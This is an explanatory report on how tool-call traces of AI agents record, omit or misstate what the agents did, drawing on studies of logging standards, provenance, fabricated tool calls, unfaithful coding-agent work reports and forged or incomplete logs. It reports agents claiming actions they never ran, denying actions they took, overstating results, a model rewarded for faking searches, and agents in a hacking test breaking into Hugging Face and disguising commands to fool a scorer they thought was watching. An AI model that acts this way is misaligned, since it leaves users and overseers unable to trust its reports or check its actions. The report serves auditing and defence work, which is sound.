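# What tool-call traces of AI agents reveal and conceal about their answers

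## What does a tool-call trace record?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a database and reading what they return before it answers. The software that runs the agent usually stores a record of those calls, known as a trace. Developers mostly use traces to find faults and slow steps. A reader who doubts an answer may want to use the trace to find out where the answer came from, but traces are much less useful for this. A trace can show that the agent ran a search, but not which result supports which sentence or whether the agent relied on any of the results.

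### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text, so a second program, the harness, opens web pages and runs calculations for it. OpenAI's account of its coding agent Codex describes the agent loop as the core logic that coordinates the user, the model and the tools. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) explains that the harness takes a user's input and has the model generate either a tool call or a reply.

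A run starts when the harness sends the model the user's question and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness runs the tool and adds the output, called an observation, to the model's next input. The model then writes another call or a final answer, which ends the run. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) represents a run of K turns as τ = (a₁, e₁, …, a_K, e_K), where each a is a tool with its arguments and each e is the evidence returned. A trace is the stored record of that sequence, plus anything else the harness logs.

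Here is an invented run. A user asks how densely populated the (equally invented) town of Harnby is, and the agent makes four calls.

| Call | Tool | Arguments | Output | Start and duration | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | "Harnby population" | "Harnby had 12,400 residents at the last census" | 10:02:11, 0.8 s | none |
| 2 | open page | the town council's home page | none | 10:02:14, 30 s | timeout |
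| 3 | search | "Harnby area" | "The municipality covers 31 square kilometres" | 10:02:46, 0.7 s | none |
| 4 | calculator | 12400 / 31 | 400 | 10:02:49, 0.1 s | none |

The agent then answers that Harnby has about 400 residents per square kilometre and that its population is growing.

These rows show that the agent searched twice, that one page never loaded, and that the calculator received exactly the two numbers the searches had returned. The reader has to find that last connection by comparing the columns, because no field links call 4 to calls 1 and 3. No field links the answer to anything either, so a reader has to check every row to discover that the remark about growth matches no output.

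### Which fields are standard

Whoever builds the harness decides what a row contains, but they can use a shared vocabulary from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how programs report on their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a run of the coding assistant VS Code Copilot as a tree, with one span for the whole run and, beneath it, one for each model call and tool execution.

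OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a tool span to include only the operation's name, plus an error type if the call failed. It recommends including the tool's name and, where the harness has them, an identifier for the call and the tool's type and description. The arguments and the result are "Opt-In", the lowest level, so neither is recorded unless someone turns it on.

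By default, software that follows the conventions should also leave out the text that passes between the user, the model and the harness. This text is often large and often private, storing it costs money, and regulations may apply. According to OpenTelemetry's explanation for Copilot users, the trace then contains only metadata, such as model names, durations and counts of tokens (the short chunks in which a model reads and writes text).

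Under these defaults, the Harnby table loses its columns for arguments and output. It lists only a search, a page that timed out, another search and a calculation, with their times. Nobody could tell from this record which town the user had asked about, or check the figure of 400. The defaults are reasonable for monitoring speed and cost, and privacy is a serious reason to keep them. But anyone who hopes to check claims afterwards has to arrange before the run for arguments and output to be recorded.

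When content recording is on, an observation can appear both on the tool's span, as the result the tool returned, and in the list of messages the harness sent to the model on its next turn, as the text the model received. The two copies will differ if the harness shortens long results to save room, and InfoQ notes that Codex's loop has to manage how much context it gives the model. An auditor who wants to know what the model could have relied on needs the copy in the message list.

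Opting in to recording content does not guarantee that the trace includes a source's text. For a document search, the conventions call for at least each document's identifier and relevance score, so the passage itself may be missing. For production systems with large or sensitive data, they recommend storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span, but they still list a common format for these references as future work.

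The field names may change too. OpenTelemetry has moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*), and the levels above predate the move. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), written for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the new repository still labels the conventions as in development, that it had no official release by August 21, 2026, and that content capture remains opt-in.

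### The provenance gap

Yu and colleagues argue that even a trace that records every argument, observation and message lacks the part that a sceptical reader needs. It lists the calls and the final answer without linking any sentence of the answer to a specific observation. They call this missing structure the provenance gap.

In their example, the question is when one of the manufacturers shown in a picture first entered motorcycle racing. A model without tools got the year wrong. An agent they had trained to state its sources got it right with three calls: an image description, optical character recognition (OCR, which reads text off a picture) and a Google search. From an ordinary trace, it would look as if the agent had looked at the picture, read the manufacturer's name off it, then searched for that name. But this agent also wrote a provenance record, which states the observation each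 sentence rests on. It cited the image description for the manufacturer's identity and the search for the date, and it didn't cite the OCR output for any claim.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the OCR call was redundant, noting that after further training the agent dropped the call and still answered correctly. Their conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The lettering might have confirmed the maker's name and so shaped the search query, even if the agent did not cite it. The later run does not settle this, because training had changed the model. They are more careful in their appendix, where they acknowledge that checking cited evidence against a claim does not prove that the model used the evidence causally. The case does show that the same list of calls would have appeared whether or not OCR contributed to the answer.

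A correct answer at the end of a trace therefore has several possible histories, and Yu and colleagues name four:

- **Faithful tool use.** The agent found the date in the search result and reported it.
- **Memorised knowledge.** The model had learned the date in training and would have given it without the search.
- **A lucky guess.** The model had no good basis for the date and happened to hit it.
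- **Ungrounded inference.** The model reasoned its way to the date from something that the observations do not bear out, say by assuming that the firm began racing in the year of its founding.

All four can produce traces with the same calls in the same order. Their results may differ on the next question, where the memorised fact may be out of date or the guess may be wrong. The ambiguity also makes training harder, because rewarding the final answer rewards every call, useful or not.

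### Procedure, support and causal dependence

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, provides terms for describing what kind of link is missing. It represents a run as a graph whose nodes are either things with content, such as a query, a web page or a claim, or events, such as a tool call. It defines nine kinds of link between the nodes and sorts them by the kind of evidence needed to establish them.

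Procedural links show which call produced an output and which step the harness passed it to next. Anyone can read them off the log, but they establish very little. If a search returns ten passages and the harness passes all ten to the model, the model has "used" all ten in this sense, though its answer may depend on only one.

An observation supports a claim if assuming the observation is true makes the claim warranted enough to meet a threshold that the annotators set in advance. A report of $2.1 billion in third-quarter revenue supports the claim that revenue exceeded $2 billion, whether or not any agent read the report. A person can judge this from the two texts alone. Citing a passage or including it in the model's input does not create support. Wang and colleagues remark that people who evaluate citations often report that a source was available as if that meant it supported the claim.

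An agent's action or answer depends causally on an observation if it would have been different had the observation been different or absent. Comparing the texts cannot show this, so someone has to rerun the agent with the observation removed or altered, or track how information flows through the run.

Applied to Harnby, and with the agent's own account of its sources added as a fourth row, the distinctions look like this:

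| Question | What it concerns | How to settle it | Origin of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the first search result reach the model? | What happened | Read the log | Instrumented |
| Are the two search results good evidence for "about 400 per square kilometre"? | Support | Compare the texts | Inferred |
| Would the figure have changed if the first search had returned 24,800 residents? | Causal dependence | Rerun with the altered result | Inferred |
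| Which result does the agent name as its source? | What the agent says | Read its citation | Declared |

An observation can support an answer that doesn't causally depend on it, and the reverse can also happen. If the model had already learned Harnby's population in training, removing the first search result might not change the answer, but the result would still support it. If the search had instead returned the capacity of Harnby's football stadium and the model had mistaken it for the population, the answer would depend entirely on an observation that didn't support it. Wang and colleagues describe a more serious case of this second kind, in which a false item in an agent's memory causes an action but doesn't justify it.

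The labels in the last column come from Wang and colleagues and indicate how far each link can be trusted. The harness records an instrumented link directly, so anyone with the log can reproduce it. An inferred link is a later judgement by a person or a model, such as an annotator's decision that a passage supports a claim. A declared link is the agent's own report. Wang and colleagues rank declared links lowest, because an agent can cite a page that does not support the sentence or that it never used. They put the reasons that an agent writes out as it works in the same class. They use a further label, "derived", for links that a program computes from the rest of the graph. In the motorcycle case, the three calls are instrumented and the agent's citations are declared. If a verifier then checks a citation against the cited output, its verdict on support is an inferred link, which does not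 establish whether the claim causally depended on that output.

### Why order in time is not dependence

The order of steps in a trace doesn't establish that one step led to the next. For this reason, Wang and colleagues deliberately record times on the nodes of their graph but include no link that means "came after". In the Harnby run, the agent searched for the town's area after a page timed out. The times don't show whether it had hoped to find the area on that page and searched because the page failed, or had meant to search for the area from the start.

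The order of steps rules out some causes, since no step can depend on an observation that arrived after it. As an exception, the log can record a cause directly when the harness itself starts a step in response to an event. For instance, if a rule says that every error triggers a retry, the rule guarantees that the error caused the retry.

Wang and colleagues recommend logging at the level of steps rather than single tokens, and spending the money on annotation and the means to replay runs. An ordinary call log already records the basic procedural links. More detail would not establish causal dependence, which requires reruns, or support, which requires someone to judge contents by an agreed standard. Their advice seems right, but it assumes that the log contains the observations. OpenTelemetry's defaults leave them out, so nobody can judge support from the resulting log, because one of the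 two texts to compare is missing.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Tests of agents do not yet reflect these distinctions. Wang and colleagues catalogue 25 benchmark entries, and none tests the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs, through memory and intermediate claims, to the final answer, its effects on the outside world and the repair of mistakes. Benchmarks for question answering over retrieved documents release evidence labels but no tool calls, while security benchmarks release tool calls and attacks but no labels that tie individual claims to evidence.

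In their view, the field lacks runs that others can replay and published labels for the links themselves, so more benchmarks of the present kind would not help much. Even with those, scoring would be awkward, because two careful annotators can draw different but defensible graphs of the same run. They might disagree, for example, over whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. A benchmark that scored agents against a single correct graph would partly measure how well the annotators agreed.

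The coverage finding warrants some caution because the survey team built its corpus from fifteen starting works and the citations around them, and rated the benchmarks without an independent second coder. The team also warns that a work's absence from its tables is no evidence that the work does not exist. For example, the catalogue omits TRACE-BENCH, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues that links each sentence of an answer to a particular tool observation. Neither the document benchmarks nor the security benchmarks make that link. TRACE-BENCH's seven tools cover image reading, search and arithmetic, so it supplies one missing part of the chain but does not test memory or recovery.

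## What can an auditor learn from the calls alone?

An auditor can often tell from a trace whether the agent did what it claims to have done, but the trace does not link the sentences of an answer to the results they are based on.

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code in the tests. In one conversation it wrote that it had done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. If the harness logged every call and none of them ran code, an auditor can refute such a claim without weighing the evidence for the answer itself.

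### Fabricated actions

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, turned this check into a rule and applied it to thirteen models. The agents used simulated tools for tasks such as looking up the weather or booking a medical appointment. Under the rule, a trace is fabricated if the agent obtained no tool output but its final answer still asserts an action or result that could only have come from a tool. Empty answers, refusals, placeholders and statements of intent do not count.

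By this rule, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B fabricated in none of their traces, Gemini-2.0-Flash in 38.5% and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B in 42.5%. These rates are lower bounds because, on the 734 traces without a tool call, the rule caught only about two thirds of the fabrications that a language model judge found. The judge agreed with 96.4% of the fabrications the rule did flag. All thirteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for the agents people use now.

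Much of the fabrication came from Gurram's harness, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer in a single response. Whenever the harness found a final answer, it ended the run without executing the call. Of the 469 proprietary-model traces with no executed call, 462 contained both a written call and a final answer. Such a trace might contain a call for the weather in Mumbai, followed by a temperature the model had made up. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of its traces in this harness, but in 93.5% when it could use its built-in tool-call format.

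Calling these models dishonest would therefore go too far, though their answers still had no basis in any tool's output. The model's own text here contains what looks like a call followed by its result, so an auditor needs the log of executed calls to see that nothing ran.

People can also miss it when an agent runs no tool and describes a plausible result. Three annotators judged 100 of the traces against short task descriptions, and Gurram compared their majority verdicts with those of a program that checked the calls, their arguments and the values in the answer. The two disagreed in 18 cases, and in eight of those the agent had done this.

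Since simulated tools might encourage fabrication, Gurram also ran a pilot with real ones (web search, a Python interpreter, a calculator and file reading). Four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks under both conditions, giving 320 pairs of runs. They fabricated in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference well within the ten-percentage-point margin Gurram had set in advance. One of the four, GPT-4.1, fabricated noticeably less with real tools. The pilot used different tasks from the main study and only one company's models, so it gives some assurance that the simulation did not cause the fabrication but doesn't confirm the main study's rates.

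Agents also deny actions they took. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted a file that Python would load in place of a trusted library. Three final reports denied that the file had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions.

### Arguments and errors

A trace that includes arguments also shows what the agent asked each tool for. This matters because a wrong argument can ruin an answer without causing an error. In another experiment, Gurram intercepted the first call of a run and swapped one argument for a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. The tool then returned Manchester's weather as normal. Gurram compared runs with and without the swap, in 376 pairs where the altered run had at least one executed call and no call that failed validation. Answers were wrong in 26.3% of the runs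 without the swap and 71.0% of those with it. It was rare for an agent to notice the odd result and repeat the call correctly.

Someone who reads only the answers would miss most of the rise in errors. Over all 1,085 pairs, the program that checked the traces found that errors rose by 22 percentage points. A panel of three language models, which compared the answers with descriptions of the tasks, found a rise of 2.5 points. An auditor with the trace could catch many of these errors by comparing the city in the user's question with the city in the executed call.

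The error column is less useful, because the absence of errors is poor evidence that the answer is right. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number found in no observation. The error check fired on 3.2% of runs with a swapped argument and on 3.5% of the same tasks without one, so it did not detect the swaps. The full monitor withheld 186 of GPT-4o-mini's answers on tasks that the checking program could score. In a parallel run without the monitor, the model got 100 of those tasks wrong, fewer than the 130 expected if the same number had been withheld at random.

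### How data passed between calls

In the Harnby run, a reader had to compare columns to see that the calculator had received the two numbers returned by the searches. This becomes impractical in a long trace, where a call may reuse a file created dozens of steps earlier and have nothing to do with the call before it. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that rebuilds the connections between calls from an ordinary chronological log, without changing the harness.

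AgentTrails first collects the strings that identify each output, such as a filename, a web address or a storage identifier. It then looks for those strings in the arguments of later calls. If K(e) is the set of identifying strings for an output e from call j, the program draws a link from e to a later call i whenever

K(e) ∩ refs(argsᵢ) ≠ ∅, with j < i,

where refs(argsᵢ) is the set of things that call i's arguments refer to. If one call saves a file as results.csv and a later call opens results.csv, the program links the two.

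Many connections leave no such string, so AgentTrails also looks for weaker signs, such as a value or search term that appears in an earlier output and a later argument. It stores these matches as candidates. A language model may then propose changes to the graph, and the program accepts only those that refer to existing nodes and fit the order of events. Exact links, candidates and the model's edits can still be told apart in the finished graph. The calculator's 12,400 in the Harnby run would count as a candidate, because the same number can appear in two places by chance.

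Wu and colleagues apply the method to a physics problem in which an agent had to calculate the frequency of a transition between two energy states of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. In the graph, physical constants and several other quantities feed into one intermediate constant. That constant feeds into two separate calculations of energy shifts, and their results lead to the final frequency. An auditor who found a mistake in the intermediate constant could see at once that it affected both shifts and the answer, which would be hard to see in a list of calls.

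Nobody yet knows how accurate such graphs are. Wu and colleagues have marked the 234 correct links in ten traces by hand and call their early results promising, but they give no error rates. The method also has trouble when the model rephrases information. If an agent reads that a firm has changed its name and then searches for the new owner, the query may share no string with the page that prompted it. Because the graph traces data from call to call, it does not establish which output supports which sentence of the final answer.

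### When the action was real and the result was not

Outright invention is the easiest kind of false report to catch from a trace. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a developer, more often overstate what their real work achieved. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and these agents. They began with cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared 339 of these claims with the records of the work and sorted them into four categories.

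| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the page still asked for 100 results |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
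| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check described an older version |

Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares cover only problems that users noticed and agents conceded, so harder-to-spot mistakes may be distributed differently.

One case shows how much an auditor can learn from the calls. A user wanted an agent to update a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and accept. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, uploaded the result to a branch (a separate line of work within the project), and reported "Done." But the user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The pull request took its changes from a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded to a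 new branch in the main copy. After the user objected, the agent's next upload also went to the wrong place. The agent then found the mistake and sent the changes to the right branch.

Every action in the report had taken place. An auditor could have confirmed the merge, the passing tests and the upload from the trace, and would have approved the report if they had checked only that these actions happened. To catch the error, the auditor would have had to compare the upload's destination with the pull request's branch. The call includes the destination used, but the correct destination depends on the task and the state of the project, so a log of calls may not show it.

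Sometimes the trace records too little to check the agent's answer. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker and filtered its output, keeping only a line that reported 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside warnings. The trace proved that the checker had run, but the filter had removed the output that could have shown whether the code was clean.

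To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues annotated 435 work reports from a separate random sample of sessions, whether or not a user had complained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if it conflicted with the records or went identifiably beyond them; the lack of a test was not enough. Claims they could not resolve for lack of records were not counted as unfaithful. The sessions came from developers who chose to log them and share them in public projects, so the figure may not apply to company codebases.

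False claims also take time to sort out. In the cases that users had challenged, this took another 4.3 user turns on average, and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time.

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector on the model GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the record of the work that preceded it, but nothing from afterwards, such as a user's complaint. It picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the record, guided by the four categories. For every claim, it returns a verdict, the relevant evidence and its reasons. As a baseline, the team gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

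The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, against 80.42% for the baseline. F1 combines precision (how many of the detector's alarms are right) with recall (how many of the real cases it catches), and macro-F1 averages the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims with equal weight. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 59.71% for the baseline, and raised fewer false alarms. FaithDetector also had to go through the report claim by claim, which the baseline did not, so the comparison doesn't show whether the categories caused the improvement.

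Some of the remaining errors depend on how much an auditor may infer from a successful call. According to one report, an installation command had created a file. The record showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked that the file existed. The annotators' rule seems better for everyday work, since few developers would confirm every routine effect. A stricter rule makes sense where a mistaken report could lead someone to release faulty software.

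FaithDetector needs much more than a list of calls. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The saved code used a "Load more" button instead, a mismatch that FaithDetector detected and the baseline missed. The agent had edited the file, and only the content of that edit showed that the claim was wrong.

### Why counting calls misleads

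*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a trace with many tool calls is a sign of careful work. Sánchez wrote a set of synthetic financial documents and 41 questions about them, then tested one model from each of six leading companies. In the "clean" condition, a model received only the documents that contained the answer. In the "buried" condition, it received the whole collection and had to find those documents.

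Burying the evidence raised the average number of tool calls by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2, depending on the model, while measured accuracy fell for all six models. Gemini-3.1-Pro went from 9.8 calls per question to 22.9, and its accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 67.5%. The harder search probably caused both the extra calls and the extra mistakes, and the agents might have done even worse with fewer calls. But an auditor who took the longer traces as evidence of better-founded answers would have been wrong.

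The fall in accuracy is less certain than the rise in calls, because only the accuracy figures depend on how Sánchez graded the answers. The grading program searched each model's answer for the expected one, so it could reject a correct answer written in an unlisted form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Sánchez's later audit also found two of the 41 questions defective. On the remaining 39, the drop was clearly distinguishable from zero for only two of the six models, from Alibaba and Google.

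A small number of calls can also mislead an auditor. In Gurram's data, Gemini-2.0-Flash hardly ever executed a call, so there was almost nothing to corrupt. As a result, it looked highly robust in an earlier analysis of the data, where it seemed to reject 95% of the wrong arguments inserted into its calls.

The number of calls also becomes a worse measure once developers reward it. OpenAI, as quoted by the web forum commenter Jayjader, described a training fault that had rewarded its model GPT-5.1 for superficial use of web tools. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator "while behaving as if it had searched." An auditor who only counted browser calls would mistake such a run for research, but one who read the calls' arguments would see arithmetic instead of a query or an address.

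It isn't obvious what an auditor should count. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a protocol for labelling traces, gives the example of a shop's agent that looks up an order, replies that the item is available in blue and asks whether to make the change. The log has one tool call, but the protocol identifies three actions: looking up the order, presenting an option and asking for permission. It treats the result of the lookup as evidence of what those actions mean, not as another action.

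Real calls can also make unrelated claims seem more credible. Sánchez documents a case from a September 2026 session in which Anthropic's model Fable 5 was helping him with the paper. The model presented accurate tables from his result files, along with three invented claims about the study. It misdescribed what one of the scripts did, said the paper did not test questions needing several linked look-ups, and based a critique on a study design it had not checked. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and challenged the model, which then wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." He treats this as a single observation and does not estimate a rate from it.

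A model may also concede a point because a user presses it, so the admission alone proves little, but Sánchez had checked the source documents. A log of the session could have confirmed that the model had read the result files, which would support the tables but none of the claims beside them. For the claim about the script, an auditor could look for an earlier call that opened it. Without one, the model had no recorded basis for its description, and even with one, someone would still have to compare the description with the script.

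## Is the trace itself complete and true?

The checks described so far all assume that the trace is complete and true. If an auditor finds no call that opened a script, the agent may never have opened it, or the harness may have failed to log the call. The harness is usually the only program that records a run. It also executes the tool calls and controls what the model sees, so the trace is partly a record of what the harness itself did.

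In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks with public source code for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They had a language model read each framework's code and quote the file and line behind every verdict. None of the sixteen kept such a record. Three kept a log that the harness could only add to, but the harness also wrote the entries. The other thirteen did not have even that. A model from another company also found no checkable record and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. The team's human reviewers did not check this property, and the audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

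Dai and colleagues call a trace "hearsay" if the only evidence for it is its writer's word. They take the term from the courtroom rule that a party's statement about its own conduct does not prove that conduct.

### What a hash chain proves

The easiest protection to add is a seal, meaning a hash chain or signature that shows whether a record has changed since its writer made it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches it. In a hash chain, the program computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

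h_k = H(h_{k−1} ‖ e_k),

where e_k is the k-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two texts end to end. Here are three entries from the Harnby run, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Input to the hash function | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search returned 12,400 residents | entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Search returned 31 square kilometres | 7c1e and entry 2 | b90a |
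| 3 | Calculator returned 400 | b90a and entry 3 | 42df |

To check the chain, a verifier recomputes all three hashes. Suppose a forger later changes 12,400 to 24,800. Entry 1 now gives a different hash, say 05b3, which doesn't match the stored 7c1e. If the forger replaces 7c1e with 05b3, entry 2 fails the check because its hash was computed from 7c1e. The forger therefore has to recompute every later hash, which changes the final one. The rewritten chain passes unless someone kept a copy of the original final hash, 42df, to compare it with.

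A seal is much stronger if someone outside the operator's control holds the final hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes putting hashes of important records on a blockchain, with trusted timestamping services as an alternative. Either method can prove that a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since, which is useful when somebody has a motive to edit the logs after an incident. A signature also shows that the holder of a particular key vouched for the entries.

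But neither ensures that an entry is true. If the harness writes 24,800 in entry 1 while passing 12,400 to the model, it computes the hash from the false text and the whole chain still verifies. The harness can leave something out just as easily. The table above omits the page that timed out between the two searches, and its hashes still match.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with the coding harness aider. They added a hash chain to its trace, then made aider record the trace falsely. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a statement that every test had passed, though the model had produced no such statement. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Hash chains work in a way that made this inevitable, but a buyer who hears that a product has "tamper-proof logs" could easily expect more.

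Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a log alone cannot settle a claim that depends on whether the log is complete. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every external email its agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sends three approved emails and logs all three. In another, it also sends a fourth without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, down to their hashes and signatures, so a rule that reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both cases. Since the claim is true in the first history and false in the second, the only sound verdict is that the log is not enough to decide.

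The claim that no email went out without approval is easier to refute than to confirm. One proven exception refutes it, but confirming it takes evidence that would have revealed any exception.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines agent nonrepudiation as having a log entry for every action of a chosen kind, such that nobody can later deny or alter who acted, what went in and out, or when in the session it happened. The paper lists a hash chain as one way to achieve this and a sandbox with a reference monitor, which checks every action, as another. A hash chain protects entries once they exist. By Zhao's argument, a chain that the harness computes over its own log cannot guarantee that every action has an entry, but a monitor that no action can bypass could.

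### Missing and false entries in ordinary use

Traces can also be incomplete when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. When Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved traces, affecting 19 of 28 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 were sent in a reply with other calls, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, and two remain unexplained.

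The rejected calls never ran, so their absence matters little to an auditor who only wants to know which commands ran. But it can hide why the agent acted as it did, because a rejection may have changed the agent's next call, and the trace shows that call without the rejection.

Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered traces with an outside record and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. SWE-agent produced four misleading traces in 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, twelve with DeepSeek V4 and fifteen with GPT-5.5 (the automated count missed four of the 19 runs above). A harness that logs one model's runs well can therefore lose entries when a developer switches to a model that behaves differently.

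A missing entry can matter more in an office, where it can hide that an employee read confidential documents before leaving for a competitor. In July 2025, a researcher at the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause this just by asking for a summary without a link to the file. The researcher came across the gap while testing a product that relied on the log, which suggests that it also occurred by accident, though nobody has published how often. That August, *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Redmond, 2025) reported that the records now included the files Copilot had consulted. Pistachio warns that logs from before the fix may still be incomplete.

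Traces can also contain actions that the agent never took. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes traces of agents that change flight bookings for simulated customers. To grade a run, a grading program resets the booking data and carries out the correct actions in the same simulated environment. The environment records the agent's actions and the grading program's actions in one list, and HAL saved that whole list as the agent's actions. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found the grading program's actions in 68% of 2,334 public traces. In 58 of those traces, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the trace contained the complete correct solution.

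An auditor using these traces to check whether an agent had changed a booking could mistake the grader's actions for the agent's. Cutting off the end of each trace would not fully solve the problem, because some of the grader's actions are in the middle. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and posted a warning in October 2026, but as of early November they had not corrected the archived traces.

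Agents may also tamper with traces. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. The agents wrongly believed the test's scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

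### Why careful reading does not settle it

Dai and colleagues tested whether an attentive reader could spot a bad trace, using five coding harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen repair tasks. They based eight tasks on real production failures and took six from an existing benchmark. In the main set, each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model, for 140 runs.

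Readers received the trace of a run and two pieces of evidence that the harness had not written: the failing test's output before the run and the code changes at the end. They had to name the fault the agent had addressed and quote the passages that supported their answer. In a separate test, they judged whether someone had altered the trace.

| Reader | Named the fault | Citations corroborated, by its own account | Citations corroborated, as measured | Altered traces flagged | Unaltered traces flagged |
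|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority verdict) | 11 of 14 runs | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

The models were good at naming the fault, but when they had only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17% of runs. The exact rates depend on the grading, which was by majority vote of three grader models. Under the strictest grader alone, Claude would have scored 72%.

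The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. A program traced each quoted passage to its source and counted it as corroborated unless the agent had written it. In one trace, a tool's output showed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote that all checks had passed. Only a quotation from the tool's output would count as corroborated. This standard is lenient, because the harness recorded the tool output and could have recorded it wrongly. Even so, the models overestimated the corroborated share of their citations by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points.

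Dai and colleagues then predicted that Claude would overrate its evidence by at least 10 points on new runs with GPT-5.5 as the agent's model, and the actual figure was 30 points. People who checked 100 of the program's labels agreed with 82. For most of the rest, they could not find the quoted passage.

For the alteration test, the team removed, rewrote or invented one message in each of 115 traces, for example by turning a failed test into a passed one. They refined the changes until a Claude model shown both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one, so the results apply to fairly careful forgeries. Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five unaltered traces. Its detection rate was 43.5 points higher than its false-alarm rate, the same gap as Claude's, so it seems to have caught more because it flagged more traces overall, not because it was better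 at telling the two kinds apart. The human readers, volunteers who knew the authors, caught fewer alterations than any of the models.

Omissions are especially hard to notice because the remaining text still reads smoothly. The team showed Claude and DeepSeek the traces that aider had falsified during the run, along with honest ones, and asked whether each was faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 traces with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Both did better with the invented statement about passing tests, which Claude flagged in all 14 traces and DeepSeek in 11. The trace contained no output from such a test, which a reader told to be suspicious can notice. When asked only what had happened, Claude quoted the statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

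### A second record outside the harness

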